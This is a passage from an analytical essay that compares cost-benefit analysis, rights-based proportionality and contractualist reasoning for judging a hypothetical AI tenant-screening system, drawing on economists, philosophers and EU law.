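The 50 people wrongly refused may reply that a gain to the company does them no good. Economists have tried to answer this objection since the early twentieth century. Vilfredo Pareto proposed that a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The letting system fails this test, as would almost any large project. In the late 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A project passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay.

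The letting system passes because the company could give $8,000 to each of the 50 and still keep $100,000 of its saving. If it actually paid them, the system would also meet Pareto's stricter test, because the 50 would break even, the other applicants would have faster answers and the company would still profit.

In practice the company would struggle to pay the right people. The figure of 50 comes from the difference between two error rates, so nobody knows who the 50 are. If the company could identify them, it would offer them flats instead. It could pay applicants in advance, before anyone knew whom the system would refuse. A member of the protected group has a 2 per cent chance of losing $8,000, which is an expected loss of $160, and gains $30 from the faster answer, so that person needs $130 to break even. Paying $130 to all 10,000 applicants would cost $1.3 million, far more than the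 company saves. Paying only the 2,000 members of the protected group would cost $260,000, which the company could afford, but it would then have to record each applicant's race or disability. The test ignores these obstacles because it requires only that the gains be large enough.

Sen calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners compensate the losers, the test is redundant because one can see directly that no one has lost. If they don't, it is unclear why people who are still looking for a flat should regard the change as an improvement just because the company could have compensated them.

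Hicks offered a better defence in 1941. A society that adopts every project with a positive total will adopt many of them, and someone who loses from one will probably gain from others, so over time nearly everyone should come out ahead without any payments. This is plausible when losses fall more or less at random, but in the letting example the errors keep falling on the same people, so their losses don't even out. A member of the protected group loses an average of $130 on each application, while anyone else gains an average of $20, because a 0.125 per cent chance of losing $8,000 costs them only $10 on average. After ten applications to companies with similar systems, the first has lost $1,300 on average and the second has gained $200.

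Adler and Posner also reject the defences based on Pareto and on Kaldor and Hicks, and offer a more modest one. They regard cost-benefit analysis as a decision procedure, a practical method for reaching good results, rather than a standard of what is right. They accept that it will sometimes approve a bad project, but think agencies should still use it if the combined cost of its mistakes and of carrying it out is lower than for any other method. They also hold that officials can combine it with concern for rights and fair distribution, so a project with a positive total need not be approved.

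This defence doesn't fully apply to private firms. Adler and Posner wrote about government agencies, and they say the right adjustments to the method depend on how competent an agency is and how closely elected politicians can monitor it. A letting company doesn't answer to elected politicians or bear the consequences when it wrongly refuses someone, so a procedure that would be accurate enough when an agency uses it may not be when the company does.

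### What an applicant's dollar weighs

Adler and Posner suggest multiplying each person's gains and losses by a factor, called a distributional weight, that reflects how much money matters to them. An extra $100 usually matters more to someone who can barely pay the rent than to someone with large savings. Sen objects that standard cost-benefit analysis weights everyone's dollars equally, regardless of poverty. Such analysis also usually measures a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, and poor people can pay less.

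In the letting example without safeguards, applicants as a group lose $100,000. If each of their dollars counts w times as much as one of the company's, the total is $500,000 minus w times $100,000. This is zero when w is five, so the system passes at any weight below five and fails at any weight above it.

Whether a weight of five is reasonable depends on who finally receives the saving. A common formula divides the richer person's income by the poorer person's and raises the result to a power. With a power of one, a weight of five means that the people who receive the saving earn five times as much as the applicants, for example $150,000 against $30,000. With a power of two, recipients earning about $67,000 would have the same weight. If competition passes the whole saving on to tenants who are no richer than the applicants, the weight is one and the total stays at $400,000. The argument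 that savings reach ordinary people therefore affects the weights, even though it adds nothing to the unweighted sum.

Giving all applicants the same weight hides how differently the two groups fare. The 2,000 members of the protected group gain $60,000 and lose $320,000, while the other 8,000 applicants gain $240,000 and lose $80,000. If only the protected group gets extra weight, its gains and losses must count about two and a half times as much as everyone else's for the total to fall to zero.

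| Whose dollars count, and how much | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally | +$400,000 | +$600,000 |
| Applicants' only | −$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Protected group's only | −$260,000 | −$100,000 |
| Everyone's, with all applicants' at five times | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Everyone's, with the protected group's at five times | −$640,000 | +$200,000 |

Even these weights may understate the harm. Sen points out that simple addition works best for small changes, because a good becomes more valuable as people have less of it. For someone on $30,000 a year, $8,000 is a large loss, and the last dollars lost hurt more than the first. Under the formula with a power of one, losing the $8,000 in a single year is as bad as losing about $9,300 would be if every dollar mattered as much as the first one lost. The 50 refusals then count as a loss of about $465,000, and the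 weight at which the system fails drops from five to about three.

Some economists would leave out the weights and use taxes and benefits to correct any unfairness, arguing that governments can redistribute money more cheaply than thousands of separate assessments can. That may work for differences in income. But a tax office cannot tell who was wrongly refused a flat, so it can help the 50 only to the extent that they are poor.

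Choosing a weight is contentious, but an assessor can often avoid settling on one. Sen recommends trying a range of weights and checking whether the ranking changes. In the letting example, the version with safeguards beats the version without them at any positive weight, because it saves applicants $200,000 and costs nobody anything. It also beats manual screening at any weight applied equally to all applicants' dollars. It loses to manual screening only if the protected group's dollars count more than seven times as much as everyone else's. An assessor who expects objections to any particular weight could report that threshold and let readers judge it.

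### Who has standing

Weights set how much a gain counts, and excluding a gain gives it a weight of zero. Economists call the question of whose benefits count "standing", and have debated it since Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts paid it too little attention. Their difficult cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals. They also listed several ways of having standing. People may take part in the decision, have their preferences counted, have their welfare counted if they cannot express preferences, or have someone they did not choose speak for them. In a typical AI assessment, the company takes part in the decision, while applicants at best have their welfare estimated by the company. The company therefore has the strongest form of standing as well as the most at stake in approval.

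The debate produced no agreed test of whose interests count. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tried to derive one from the method's own value assumptions and, as Dobes recounts, ended up ignoring national borders. Whittington and MacRae replied that an analysis without boundaries would never end. Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, argued that the question of standing is the same as the question of rights. In the version Dobes reports, a country's analyses count only people who could go to court there, so an American analysis would leave out Canadians poisoned by an American factory. According to Gayer and Viscusi, in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Benefits*, later work suggests that the principles of cost-benefit analysis cannot settle standing, which depends on society's ethical consensus, especially as expressed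 in legal rights. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies offer only permissive or vague instructions on the question.

This weakens the claim that adding up benefits is neutral until someone leaves a group out, because somebody must first decide whose benefits to include, a choice that arithmetic can't settle. But none of these approaches excludes a firm merely for being a firm. The letting company operates in the country, obeys its laws and can sue in its courts.

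Legality matters because, as Dobes notes, analysts do not normally count gains from illegitimate behaviour. A burglar's profit, for example, does not offset the victim's loss. If the sixteen-to-one difference in wrongful refusals amounts to unlawful discrimination, part or all of the company's saving may be an illegitimate gain. The company saves money by employing fewer staff, which is legal, so the analyst would need to estimate how much it would still save with a lawful system. If no lawful version exists, the whole $500,000 is excluded and the total is a loss of $100,000. Boardman and colleagues add that analysts must decide which preferences count as well as which people. Some landlords might pay extra for a system that kept the protected group out, and an analyst who counted every payment would have to record their satisfaction as a benefit.

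Other profits add nothing to the total because they only move money from one person to another. Dobes gives the example of a town that builds a stadium. Its hotels and restaurants earn more, but for the country as a whole, their extra profit may just be money that businesses in another town would have earned. Suppose the letting company used its system to find applicants desperate enough to pay a $20 fee. If 10,000 people paid, the company would gain $200,000 and they would lose $200,000, so the total would not change. An assessor who listed the fee income as a benefit but forgot to list the fees as a cost would overstate the total by $200,000.

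The American state laws make this mistake easy, because they count benefits to the firm but count harms only when they fall on consumers. If the letting company wins $200,000 of business from a rival, its assessor can record the gain but has nowhere to record the rival's loss. The reverse error is to count one saving twice. If the company saves $500,000 and passes $300,000 of it to landlords through lower fees, the total benefit is still $500,000.

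The saving on staff raises the same question. It is a real gain if the former screeners move to other useful work, because society then gets both the screening and the other work. If they cannot find jobs, the company has merely kept the wages it used to pay them. Assuming the whole $500,000 was wages, the total stays positive as long as the former staff lose less than $400,000 of it. If they lose more, the system makes people worse off overall, even counting the company's saving. The state laws do not cover this, since a former employee's lost wages are not a risk to the consumer.

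### Patients and research subjects

Two older fields compare benefits with risks and leave commercial gain out. Under the Common Rule, the main US rule on research with human subjects, a review board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. A drug company's expected sales count as neither. Under guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, even payments to subjects are not benefits to be weighed against the risks, so a board may not treat a risky study as acceptable because it pays well. This is nearly the opposite of the Kaldor-Hicks test, in which compensation that nobody pays can justify a loss.

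EU medical device law, which weighs a device's risks against its benefits to the patient, is narrower still. It defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health, so the firm's revenue does not count.

Without safeguards, the letting system would fail under either approach. An average applicant gains $30 and faces a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $8,000, an expected loss of $40. Safeguards cut the expected loss to $20, so the system would pass for the average applicant. It would still fail for members of the protected group, who would face an expected loss of $80 for the same $30 gain.

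Defenders of the full sum reply that these rules govern a different relationship. Doctors and researchers owe a duty of care to patients and volunteers, who often cannot judge the risks themselves. The rules keep a sponsor's profit from influencing how much danger those people face. A letting company and an applicant are ordinary parties to a possible contract, and each may pursue its own interests. Even the research rule counts the knowledge gained, which benefits people other than the subjects.

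EU data protection law supports this reply up to a point. A firm may use personal data if it needs them for a "legitimate interest", unless the person's own interests or rights override it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' data to sponsors for payment. A firm's gain can therefore be weighed against a person's privacy, even though EU law treats privacy as a fundamental right. Unlike a plain sum of benefits, however, the law counts that gain only if the interest is lawful and the firm shows that it needs the data for the purpose. Firms also cannot rely on this ground for fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, which are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a statute authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The letting company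 could therefore rely on its commercial interest only if its staff took a real part in the decisions.

The reply from different relationships also proves less than its defenders need. It makes the relevance of profit depend on what the organisation owes the people affected, and many uses of AI fall somewhere between a clinic and a market. A hospital that uses software to rank patients owes them much the same as the researcher does. A public housing office exists to serve the families whose applications it sorts, but taxpayers also have a claim because its savings go to them. Even the private letting company is not quite an ordinary bargainer, because applicants cannot negotiate over the screening and every other company in town may use the same software.

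An assessor who is unsure whether profit belongs in the comparison can calculate the total twice, once with it and once without. In the letting example, this would show that approval of the version without safeguards rests entirely on the company's gain. Similarly, a textbook that Dobes cites recommends a national analysis for regional projects, with a local one beside it if the client wants one. But Dobes says most consultants, at least in Australia, use only the approach their clients prefer.

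## The view that rights limit what benefits can justify

On the second of the three views, an applicant's rights limit what the company may do to that applicant for other people's benefit, so the company's saving, however large, doesn't settle whether it may use the letting system. In the strict form of this view, no amount of benefit to others can justify certain wrongs. In the moderate form, a government or a company may limit a right only if the limit passes the proportionality test, which requires it to have a legitimate aim, help to achieve that aim, go no further than necessary and not be excessive.

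### Rights as trumps

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the strict form of this view its best-known image when he wrote that "individual rights are political trumps held by individuals." *Reason* magazine's review of his 1977 book, *Taking Rights Seriously*, quotes the full definition, under which a person has a right when a collective goal is not a good enough reason to deny them something or to impose a loss on them. Just as a low trump beats the highest card of any other suit, a right defeats the usual argument for a policy, that people will be better off on the whole.

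In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner before terrorists could crash it into a target. In such a case, the passengers would probably die anyway, and shooting the plane down might save thousands of people on the ground. The court held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere objects and violates their dignity, and it did not compare the number of lives on each side.

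Dworkin allowed more exceptions than his metaphor of rights as trumps implies. In a 1970 essay he accepted that a government may override a right to protect the rights of others or to prevent a catastrophe, but not for an ordinary gain. Even people who disputed the rest of the essay agreed with this limit. One critic conceded in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a community may not lock up one of its members merely because it would be "a little happier" if it did.

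Dworkin's argument that rights are trumps concerned which preferences go into the sum of benefits. People have preferences about their own lives and about how others should fare, and an analyst who counts every preference counts both kinds. If enough landlords would pay to keep a protected group out, the sum favours a system that excludes that group. Dworkin thought that rights exist partly to stop majorities from winning in this way.

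Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, made a similar complaint about courts. In *Proportionality* he criticizes the test that most European courts use, calling it a misguided quest for precision and objectivity, and argues that judges should deal directly with the moral questions in a dispute. Critics of balancing worry about cases like one from 1994, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics after weighing the film-makers' freedom of expression against the believers' feelings. A judge who weighs interests this way would probably give the landlords' dislike of the protected group very little weight, but on the strict form of the view it has none, however many landlords share it.

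### What the error rates show

Applying the strict form to the letting company requires saying which right the company violates. It can't be a right never to be wrongly refused, because the staff who screened by hand also made mistakes, and no landlord could choose tenants if even one mistake were an unjustifiable wrong. A right not to face a higher chance of a mistake because of one's race or disability is more plausible. Without safeguards, the system's extra errors fall on 2 per cent of the protected group and 0.125 per cent of everyone else, and the safeguards leave that sixteen-to-one ratio unchanged. Someone who thinks this ratio violates the right would therefore reject the system with or without safeguards, even if it saved the company $50 million.

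However, the ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes only the errors the system adds. Suppose staff used to wrongly refuse 5 per cent of each group.

| Wrongful refusals a year | Protected group (2,000 applicants) | Other applicants (8,000) | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 (5%) | 400 (5%) | 1 to 1 |
| System without safeguards | 140 (7%) | 410 (5.1%) | 1.4 to 1 |
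| System with safeguards | 120 (6%) | 405 (5.1%) | 1.2 to 1 |

On these figures the system makes an even-handed process unequal, but by far less than the sixteen-to-one ratio suggests. If staff had instead wrongly refused 2 per cent of the protected group and 4.875 per cent of the others, the system without safeguards would narrow the gap, bringing the rates to 4 and 5 per cent. An assessor who cares about equality between the groups would then have less to object to than before, but one who cares about the 40 extra people wrongly refused in the protected group would have just as much to object to.

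The ratio also depends on the choice of denominator. Only applicants who deserved a flat can be wrongly refused one, so an analyst might count only them. If half the protected group and four-fifths of the others deserved a flat, the extra error rates become 4 per cent and 0.16 per cent, a ratio of about twenty-six to one. None of this excuses a company that has discriminated, but it means an assessor can't infer a violation from a ratio alone.

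European discrimination law contains both forms of the view. Under a 2000 EU directive that covers housing, a landlord who turns people away because of their ethnic origin can't justify the decision by the money it saved. But the landlord may keep a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Screening software that doesn't use ethnicity but relies on facts correlated with it would normally fall under the second rule, so the company's lawyers would argue about proportionality.

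### The four steps

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies the same idea to rights in general. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, explains in a submission on the AI Act that any limit on a Charter right must be proportionate and respect the "essence" of the right. The limit must also be set out in law and either serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. The essence requirement adds a strict rule to the moderate form of the view, because no benefit can justify compromising the essence of a right. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and it reached that conclusion without weighing the law's benefits against the right.

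The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The test applies to a private letting company indirectly, through the data protection impact assessment, in which the company must judge whether its processing is necessary and proportionate.

The company must first name a legitimate aim, which could be cheaper and faster screening, since the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. The $500,000 therefore counts here too, but as part of a freedom that the assessor must weigh against other rights, not as a sum to add to a total. The aim must also be important enough to justify the harm. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, cite the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on Google's search results, which held that "merely the economic interest" of the company could not justify a potentially serious interference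 with privacy. If the wrongful refusals are serious, the letting company may have to rely on the faster answers as well as its saving.

The next step is suitability. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose account of the test is the best known, illustrates suitability with a law that required falconers to pass a shooting examination. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the examination did nothing to promote good falconry. Few measures fail at this step, and the letting system passes because it saves time and money.

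The necessity step rules out more measures. When two means serve the aim equally well, the law permits only the one that interferes less with the right. Germany once banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses so that shoppers would not mistake them for chocolate. The court struck down the ban, holding that a label would have protected shoppers just as well. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy describes this step as an application of Pareto's standard, because one side can gain without the other losing.

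The letting system without safeguards fails the necessity step. Adding the safeguards costs nothing, leaves the company's $500,000 saving and the faster answers for applicants unchanged, and spares 25 people a wrongful refusal. The company therefore can't justify those 25 refusals, and nobody has to put a price on a lost home to reach that result. An analyst who adds up gains and losses would also prefer the safeguards when comparing both versions. But an analyst who compared the version without them only with manual screening would find a gain of $400,000 and approve it. That version would fail the necessity step even if the saving were ten times as large.

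Safeguards are rarely free in practice. If they cost $50,000 a year, the version without them would cut costs slightly more, so the two versions would no longer be equally suitable, and on Alexy's definition the case would go on to the final step. The two views also differ on how much the company should then spend. In the example, avoiding the 25 refusals is worth $200,000, so an analyst who weights every dollar equally would recommend spending at most that much on safeguards, while the moderate form sets no fixed limit.

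The result of the necessity step also depends on how the company words its aim. If the aim is to find reliable tenants, having staff screen applicants by hand may work just as well with fewer wrongful refusals, and the system then fails the step even with safeguards. If the aim is to find them cheaply and within a day, manual screening isn't a real alternative. The company writes its own statement of purpose, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone questions the wording.

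### Weighing on a scale of 1, 2 and 4

With safeguards, the system reaches the last step, proportionality in the narrow sense, where the assessor has to decide whether the benefit is important enough to justify the unavoidable harm. Under Alexy's rule for this step, the Law of Balancing, the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

To show that such judgements have a structure, Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, writes the rule as a fraction:

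Weight of the right = (severity of the interference × abstract weight × reliability of the evidence) ÷ (the same three factors for the competing interest)

A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. The competing interest's score depends on how badly it would suffer if nobody interfered with the right. Abstract weight, the importance of a right apart from any particular case, cancels out when it is equal on both sides. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the competing interest prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the decision-maker may decide either way.

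Alexy's main example is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, which scores 4 on Alexy's scale. It read "born murderer" as part of a running joke and found at most moderate harm to the officer, which scores 2. Freedom of expression prevailed by 4 to 2, and the magazine owed nothing for that phrase. But the court found "cripple" humiliating and therefore a serious harm. This produced a stalemate of 4 to 4, and the court let the award stand for that word.

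The scores double at each grade because Alexy wants protection to rise faster than the severity of the interference. The effect is clearest on his finer scale, which has nine grades from 1 to 256. On that scale, a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub would give the right to liberty a weight of 256. If the grades ran from 1 to 9 and one subtracted instead of dividing, the weight would be only 8. Alexy uses this faster rise in protection to answer critics who fear that balancing weakens rights.

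Whether the letting company may use the system depends on how the burdens on each side are graded. An assessor might grade discriminatory refusal of a home as serious and the loss of the software as light, because the company could go on letting flats as it did before. The applicants' right then has a weight of 4, and the company may not use the system even with safeguards. If the assessor grades the loss of $500,000 a year as moderate, the weight falls to 2 and the company still may not use the system. If the assessor also grades the refusals as moderate, the result is a stalemate. In a tobacco case that Alexy cites, the Federal Constitutional Court graded compulsory health warnings as a light interference with the producers' business. Alexy adds that a total ban on tobacco products would be a serious one. Losing one screening tool is closer to the warnings, which favours the applicants.

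The number of people affected matters much less here than in a cost-benefit analysis. If ten times as many applicants got faster answers and the number of wrongful refusals stayed the same, the cost-benefit total would rise by $2.7 million. On Alexy's scale, a faster answer is a light benefit whether 10,000 or 100,000 people get it, unless the assessor decides that the larger number makes it more important. This keeps small gains to many people from outweighing harm to a few. It also means that 20 wrongful refusals and 2,000 can receive the same grade, which is harder to defend.

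The factor for evidence creates a different problem. Alexy assigns 1 to reliable assumptions, ½ to plausible ones and ¼ to those that are merely not evidently false. In his example, the German legislature could not prove that banning cannabis protected public health, so the importance of the ban dropped from 4 to 2. The interference with people's liberty was certain and kept its full score, so uncertainty helped the right. When an AI system makes mistakes, uncertainty usually helps the company instead, because it knows its saving from the payroll but can only estimate the number of wrongful refusals. If the refusals are serious but the evidence for them is only plausible, their score drops from 4 to 2, which produces a stalemate with a moderate burden on the company. With weaker evidence the score drops to 1 and the company wins, so a company does better if it finds out less about its errors.

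Alexy replies to critics such as Tsakyrakis that each number stands for a claim, such as that an interference is serious, which somebody has to justify by legal and moral argument. His example is the word "cripple", which the court could not have graded without a view about what humiliates a disabled person. This reply is convincing where judges publish their reasons, but less so for an assessor who enters a 2 in a form without explaining it. The criticism may also apply only to Alexy's formula and not to the proportionality test itself, since *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory fits the German court's decisions only partly, and fits worst where the court strikes a statute down.

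### Whether a firm may manage rights as risks

European assessments describe possible harm as a "risk to rights", with a likelihood and a severity, and some lawyers think this wording makes violations look tolerable. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, trace the problem to the origins of risk assessment, which deals with damage that people can count. In their example, a technology purifies a lake but is toxic to its 100 fish. A planner who projects a 20 per cent loss expects to lose 20 fish and can compare that with the value of clean water. Fundamental rights, they argue, are "moral boundary markers". Violations may differ in scale or in how deliberate they are, but each is a serious wrong, and they cannot simply be ranked from trivial to serious. On this argument, a letting company that reports a 0.5 per cent risk of wrongful refusal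 treats the 50 applicants affected like the fish, as a loss to be weighed against benefits.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act allows a developer to leave an "acceptable" risk to fundamental rights in place. Mantelero compares this wording with data protection law and argues that a high remaining risk is never acceptable, although lawyers may still balance competing rights against one another in the ordinary way. On this reading, a company could not justify a high risk of discrimination by the money it saves, but it could argue that its own freedom to do business deserves some protection.

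Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think that measuring risk is compatible with protecting rights, provided the measurement takes the right form. They object to measuring risk only by multiplying probability by severity, because an extreme harm with a tiny probability would then count as a minimal risk. On their reading, the act puts severity first and probability second. For instance, it bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how often this would cause harm. They hold that an interference with the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, which is the strict form of the view that rights limit what benefits can justify.

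For other cases they describe two rounds of balancing. The first weighs the harm to rights against the purpose of the system, including the deployer's freedom to do business. The second weighs the reduction in risk against the burden that regulation places on developers, deployers and regulators. The firm's interests count in both rounds, so an assessor could easily count the same money twice. For example, the letting company's $500,000 saving is part of its system's purpose and also most of what the company would lose if a regulator banned the system.

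Gasiola and colleagues are more worried about "risk hacking", in which a firm picks whichever method of measurement gives the lowest risk. The letting company could report that any one application has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in an extra wrongful refusal, or that some such refusals are practically certain every year. Both statements are true, but the first sounds much safer. A firm could also treat harms it has never observed as having a probability of zero, which rewards it for not looking. This is a real temptation in tenant screening, because a company rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have behaved as a tenant. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations.

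Defenders of risk assessment can reply that the strict view applies to very few rights. The bans on torture and slavery allow no exceptions, but most other rights must, because they conflict with one another. The *Titanic* court could not have treated both the magazine's freedom and the officer's dignity as trumps. A lawyer who calls every interference with a right a violation skips the step where a court asks whether the interference is justified.

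Malgieri and Santos treat whether a right has been violated as a yes-or-no question, but they hold that interference comes in degrees. They compare staring at someone in a crowd, filming them there, filming them through their living-room window and filming them in the toilet. All four interfere with private life, but only the more severe ones are clearly violations. The Court of Justice has also referred to measuring how serious an interference is, so grading is part of protecting rights, not a substitute for it. Malgieri and Santos accept the objection to counting only tangible damage, because a person can suffer a violation without losing money or health. Article 27 of the AI Act refers to risks of harm, but *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that a direct impact on fundamental rights is also possible, provided that the assessor takes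 an appropriate approach to legal risk.

A rule that forbids violations also gives little help to a company that doesn't yet know whether it would commit one. Yeung and Bygrave address this problem by starting from clear violations, such as a smart speaker that records everything a household says in order to target advertising. They hold that a firm may not lawfully go ahead with these, and use them as a benchmark for cases where it is uncertain whether a system would violate a right. In the uncertain cases, the firm must estimate severity and probability to judge the risk that it will violate a right, not to decide how much violation to tolerate. The higher the severity and probability, the stricter the firm's safeguards must be before it may proceed, if it may proceed at all.

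Malgieri and Santos object that this leaves the firm without concrete criteria, since its only guide is how closely a case resembles a clear violation, and people will disagree about which violations are clear. A letting system that marked applicants down for their ethnicity would be an easy case. One that relies on postcodes and previous addresses, and makes somewhat more mistakes about the protected group than the staff did, is borderline. Under Yeung and Bygrave's approach, the firm would adopt stricter safeguards, but it wouldn't know how many extra refusals are too many.

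## The view that each affected person must be given a reason and a say

On the third view, the company owes a justification to each person its system affects, and it can't justify a loss to the person who bears it by pointing to the total benefit. The American philosopher John Rawls gave this objection its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A student can sensibly borrow money for a degree because the person who accepts the loss now gets the larger gain later. Utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy produces the greatest sum of welfare, extends this reasoning to a whole society as though it were one person. Rawls concluded that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." An applicant wrongly refused a flat doesn't benefit from the faster answers other applicants get.

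Distributional weights don't meet this objection. An analyst who counts a poor applicant's dollars five times still ends with one sum, so enough small gains to other people will outweigh that applicant's loss. Treating rights as limits prevents this, but only for losses that a right covers. The third view applies to any loss, and the test is whether the person who bears it could reasonably object.

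### Comparing objections in pairs

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, made this into a test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his view, called contractualism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it would do to an individual, and the test is to compare the strongest individual objection on each side.

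In Scanlon's example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a worker, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing Jones means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon holds that the station must interrupt it however many people are watching. No viewer's reason to see those 15 minutes is nearly as strong as Jones's reason to want the shocks to stop, and adding up the viewers' annoyance doesn't change this, because nobody suffers the total.

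In the letting example with safeguards, the system wrongly refuses 25 more applicants than the staff did, and each loses $8,000. No other applicant gains more than $30. If objections are compared one person against another, a wrongly refused applicant's objection to the system is far stronger than any other applicant's objection to waiting for an answer, whether 10,000 or ten million people are waiting.

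The company's saving is harder to weigh, because the objection to losing it belongs to the owners. A sole owner would lose $500,000 a year under manual screening, far more in dollars than anyone else. If 10,000 shareholders owned the company equally, each would lose $50 a year, and the objection would be trivial. Scanlon doesn't measure objections in dollars, and half a million may matter less to a rich owner's life than a home does to an applicant's. Still, the verdict can depend on who owns the company, whereas adding up everyone's gains and losses gives the same total whoever owns it.

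The figure of 25 also leaves out some objections, because it is the difference between two sets of mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that staff wrongly refuse 500 applicants a year and the system wrongly refuses 525, and that 300 people would lose out either way. Then 225 people lose a flat only if the company adopts the system, and 200 lose one only if it doesn't. Each of the 200 has as strong an objection to manual screening as each of the 225 has to the software, so comparing them in pairs gives a tie. Scanlon lets numbers break ties, because otherwise it would make no difference that one more person was in danger. On this view, manual screening is then the better choice, because fewer people have an objection to it. Counting people this way brings the view closer to the total than the World Cup example suggests, although the thousands of $30 gains are still left out.

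Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, looked for a principle between adding up everyone's claims and comparing them strictly in pairs in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Many people think one should save a large number of people from permanent confinement to bed rather than save one person from death, which strict comparison in pairs can't support. Many also think one should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, which a plain sum can't support.

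Voorhoeve proposes adding up claims, but only those strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim, an approach called limited aggregation. A claim is relevant if its holder, forced to choose between the two, would be permitted to satisfy their own. Someone may save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, so a claim to keep one's legs is relevant to a claim to life. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a life, however many there are.

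A $30 convenience is plainly not relevant beside the loss of a home, so the benefit of faster answers does not count. But suppose that slow screening forced some applicants to pay $2,000 each for temporary lodging. A person could perhaps justify keeping $2,000 rather than sparing a stranger an $8,000 loss. These claims would then be relevant and would add up, and if strength is proportional to dollars, more than 100 of them would outweigh the 25 refusals. A claim becomes relevant somewhere between $30 and $2,000, and it is hard to say where without being arbitrary.

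Limited aggregation also has trouble with repeated decisions. If each person deals with 300 systems like this one over a lifetime, and everyone faces the same risk of mistakes, the average person gains $9,000 from faster answers and expects to lose $6,000 through wrongful refusals. Most people would probably accept the 300 systems as a package, but an assessor who applied Voorhoeve's principle to one system at a time would reject them all.

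### Prospects and outcomes

This suggests judging a system by what each person can expect from it beforehand, rather than by what happens to the unluckiest person. The per-person figures for the version with safeguards are below.

| Applicant | Extra chance of a wrongful refusal | Expected loss | Value of faster answer | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.25% | $20 | $30 | +$10 |
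| Member of the protected group | 1% | $80 | $30 | −$50 |
| Anyone else | 0.0625% | $5 | $30 | +$25 |

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the use of prospects with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a limp for life. The other has a 99.9 per cent chance of fully protecting any given child and otherwise does nothing, so about 1,000 will die, and nobody can tell which.

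Someone who judges by outcomes must choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies under the second has a stronger objection than a child who limps under the first. But any parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose the second. Frick holds that the government can justify the second vaccine to every child, since it was the better gamble for each. If doctors could name in advance the 1,000 children it would fail, the government could not justify it to those children in this way, because they would have no chance of benefiting.

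Judging by outcomes alone also forbids too much. Delivery vans kill people, and any one customer's gain from a delivery is trivial compared with a death. In a large enough population, almost every useful practice gravely harms someone, and so does going without it.

Prospects have the opposite defect, since an assessor can use them to justify almost anything by choosing the right description of the people affected. The average applicant's prospect is a gain of $10. An assessor who uses only this average can tell all 10,000 applicants that the system is a good bet for them, but this is false for 2,000 of them. An assessor can also describe people even more vaguely. Suppose each person imagines having an equal chance of being any applicant, owner, landlord or employee. The prospect is then positive whenever the total is positive, so the view becomes the one it was meant to oppose. The economist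 John Harsanyi used similar reasoning in the 1950s to defend utilitarianism. Rawls also asked people to choose principles without knowing who they would be, but denied them any estimate of the odds, partly to avoid this result.

A person's prospects also depend on what the assessor has found out. Many screening systems apply a fixed rule, so the same file gets the same answer every time. The 1 per cent figure therefore reflects the company's ignorance of which applicants the rule will fail, rather than any randomness in the rule. If the company tested the software on old applications, it might find that most of the 20 extra refusals in the protected group fell on people who had lived with relatives and so had no rental history. Those people's prospects would then be much worse than a loss of $50.

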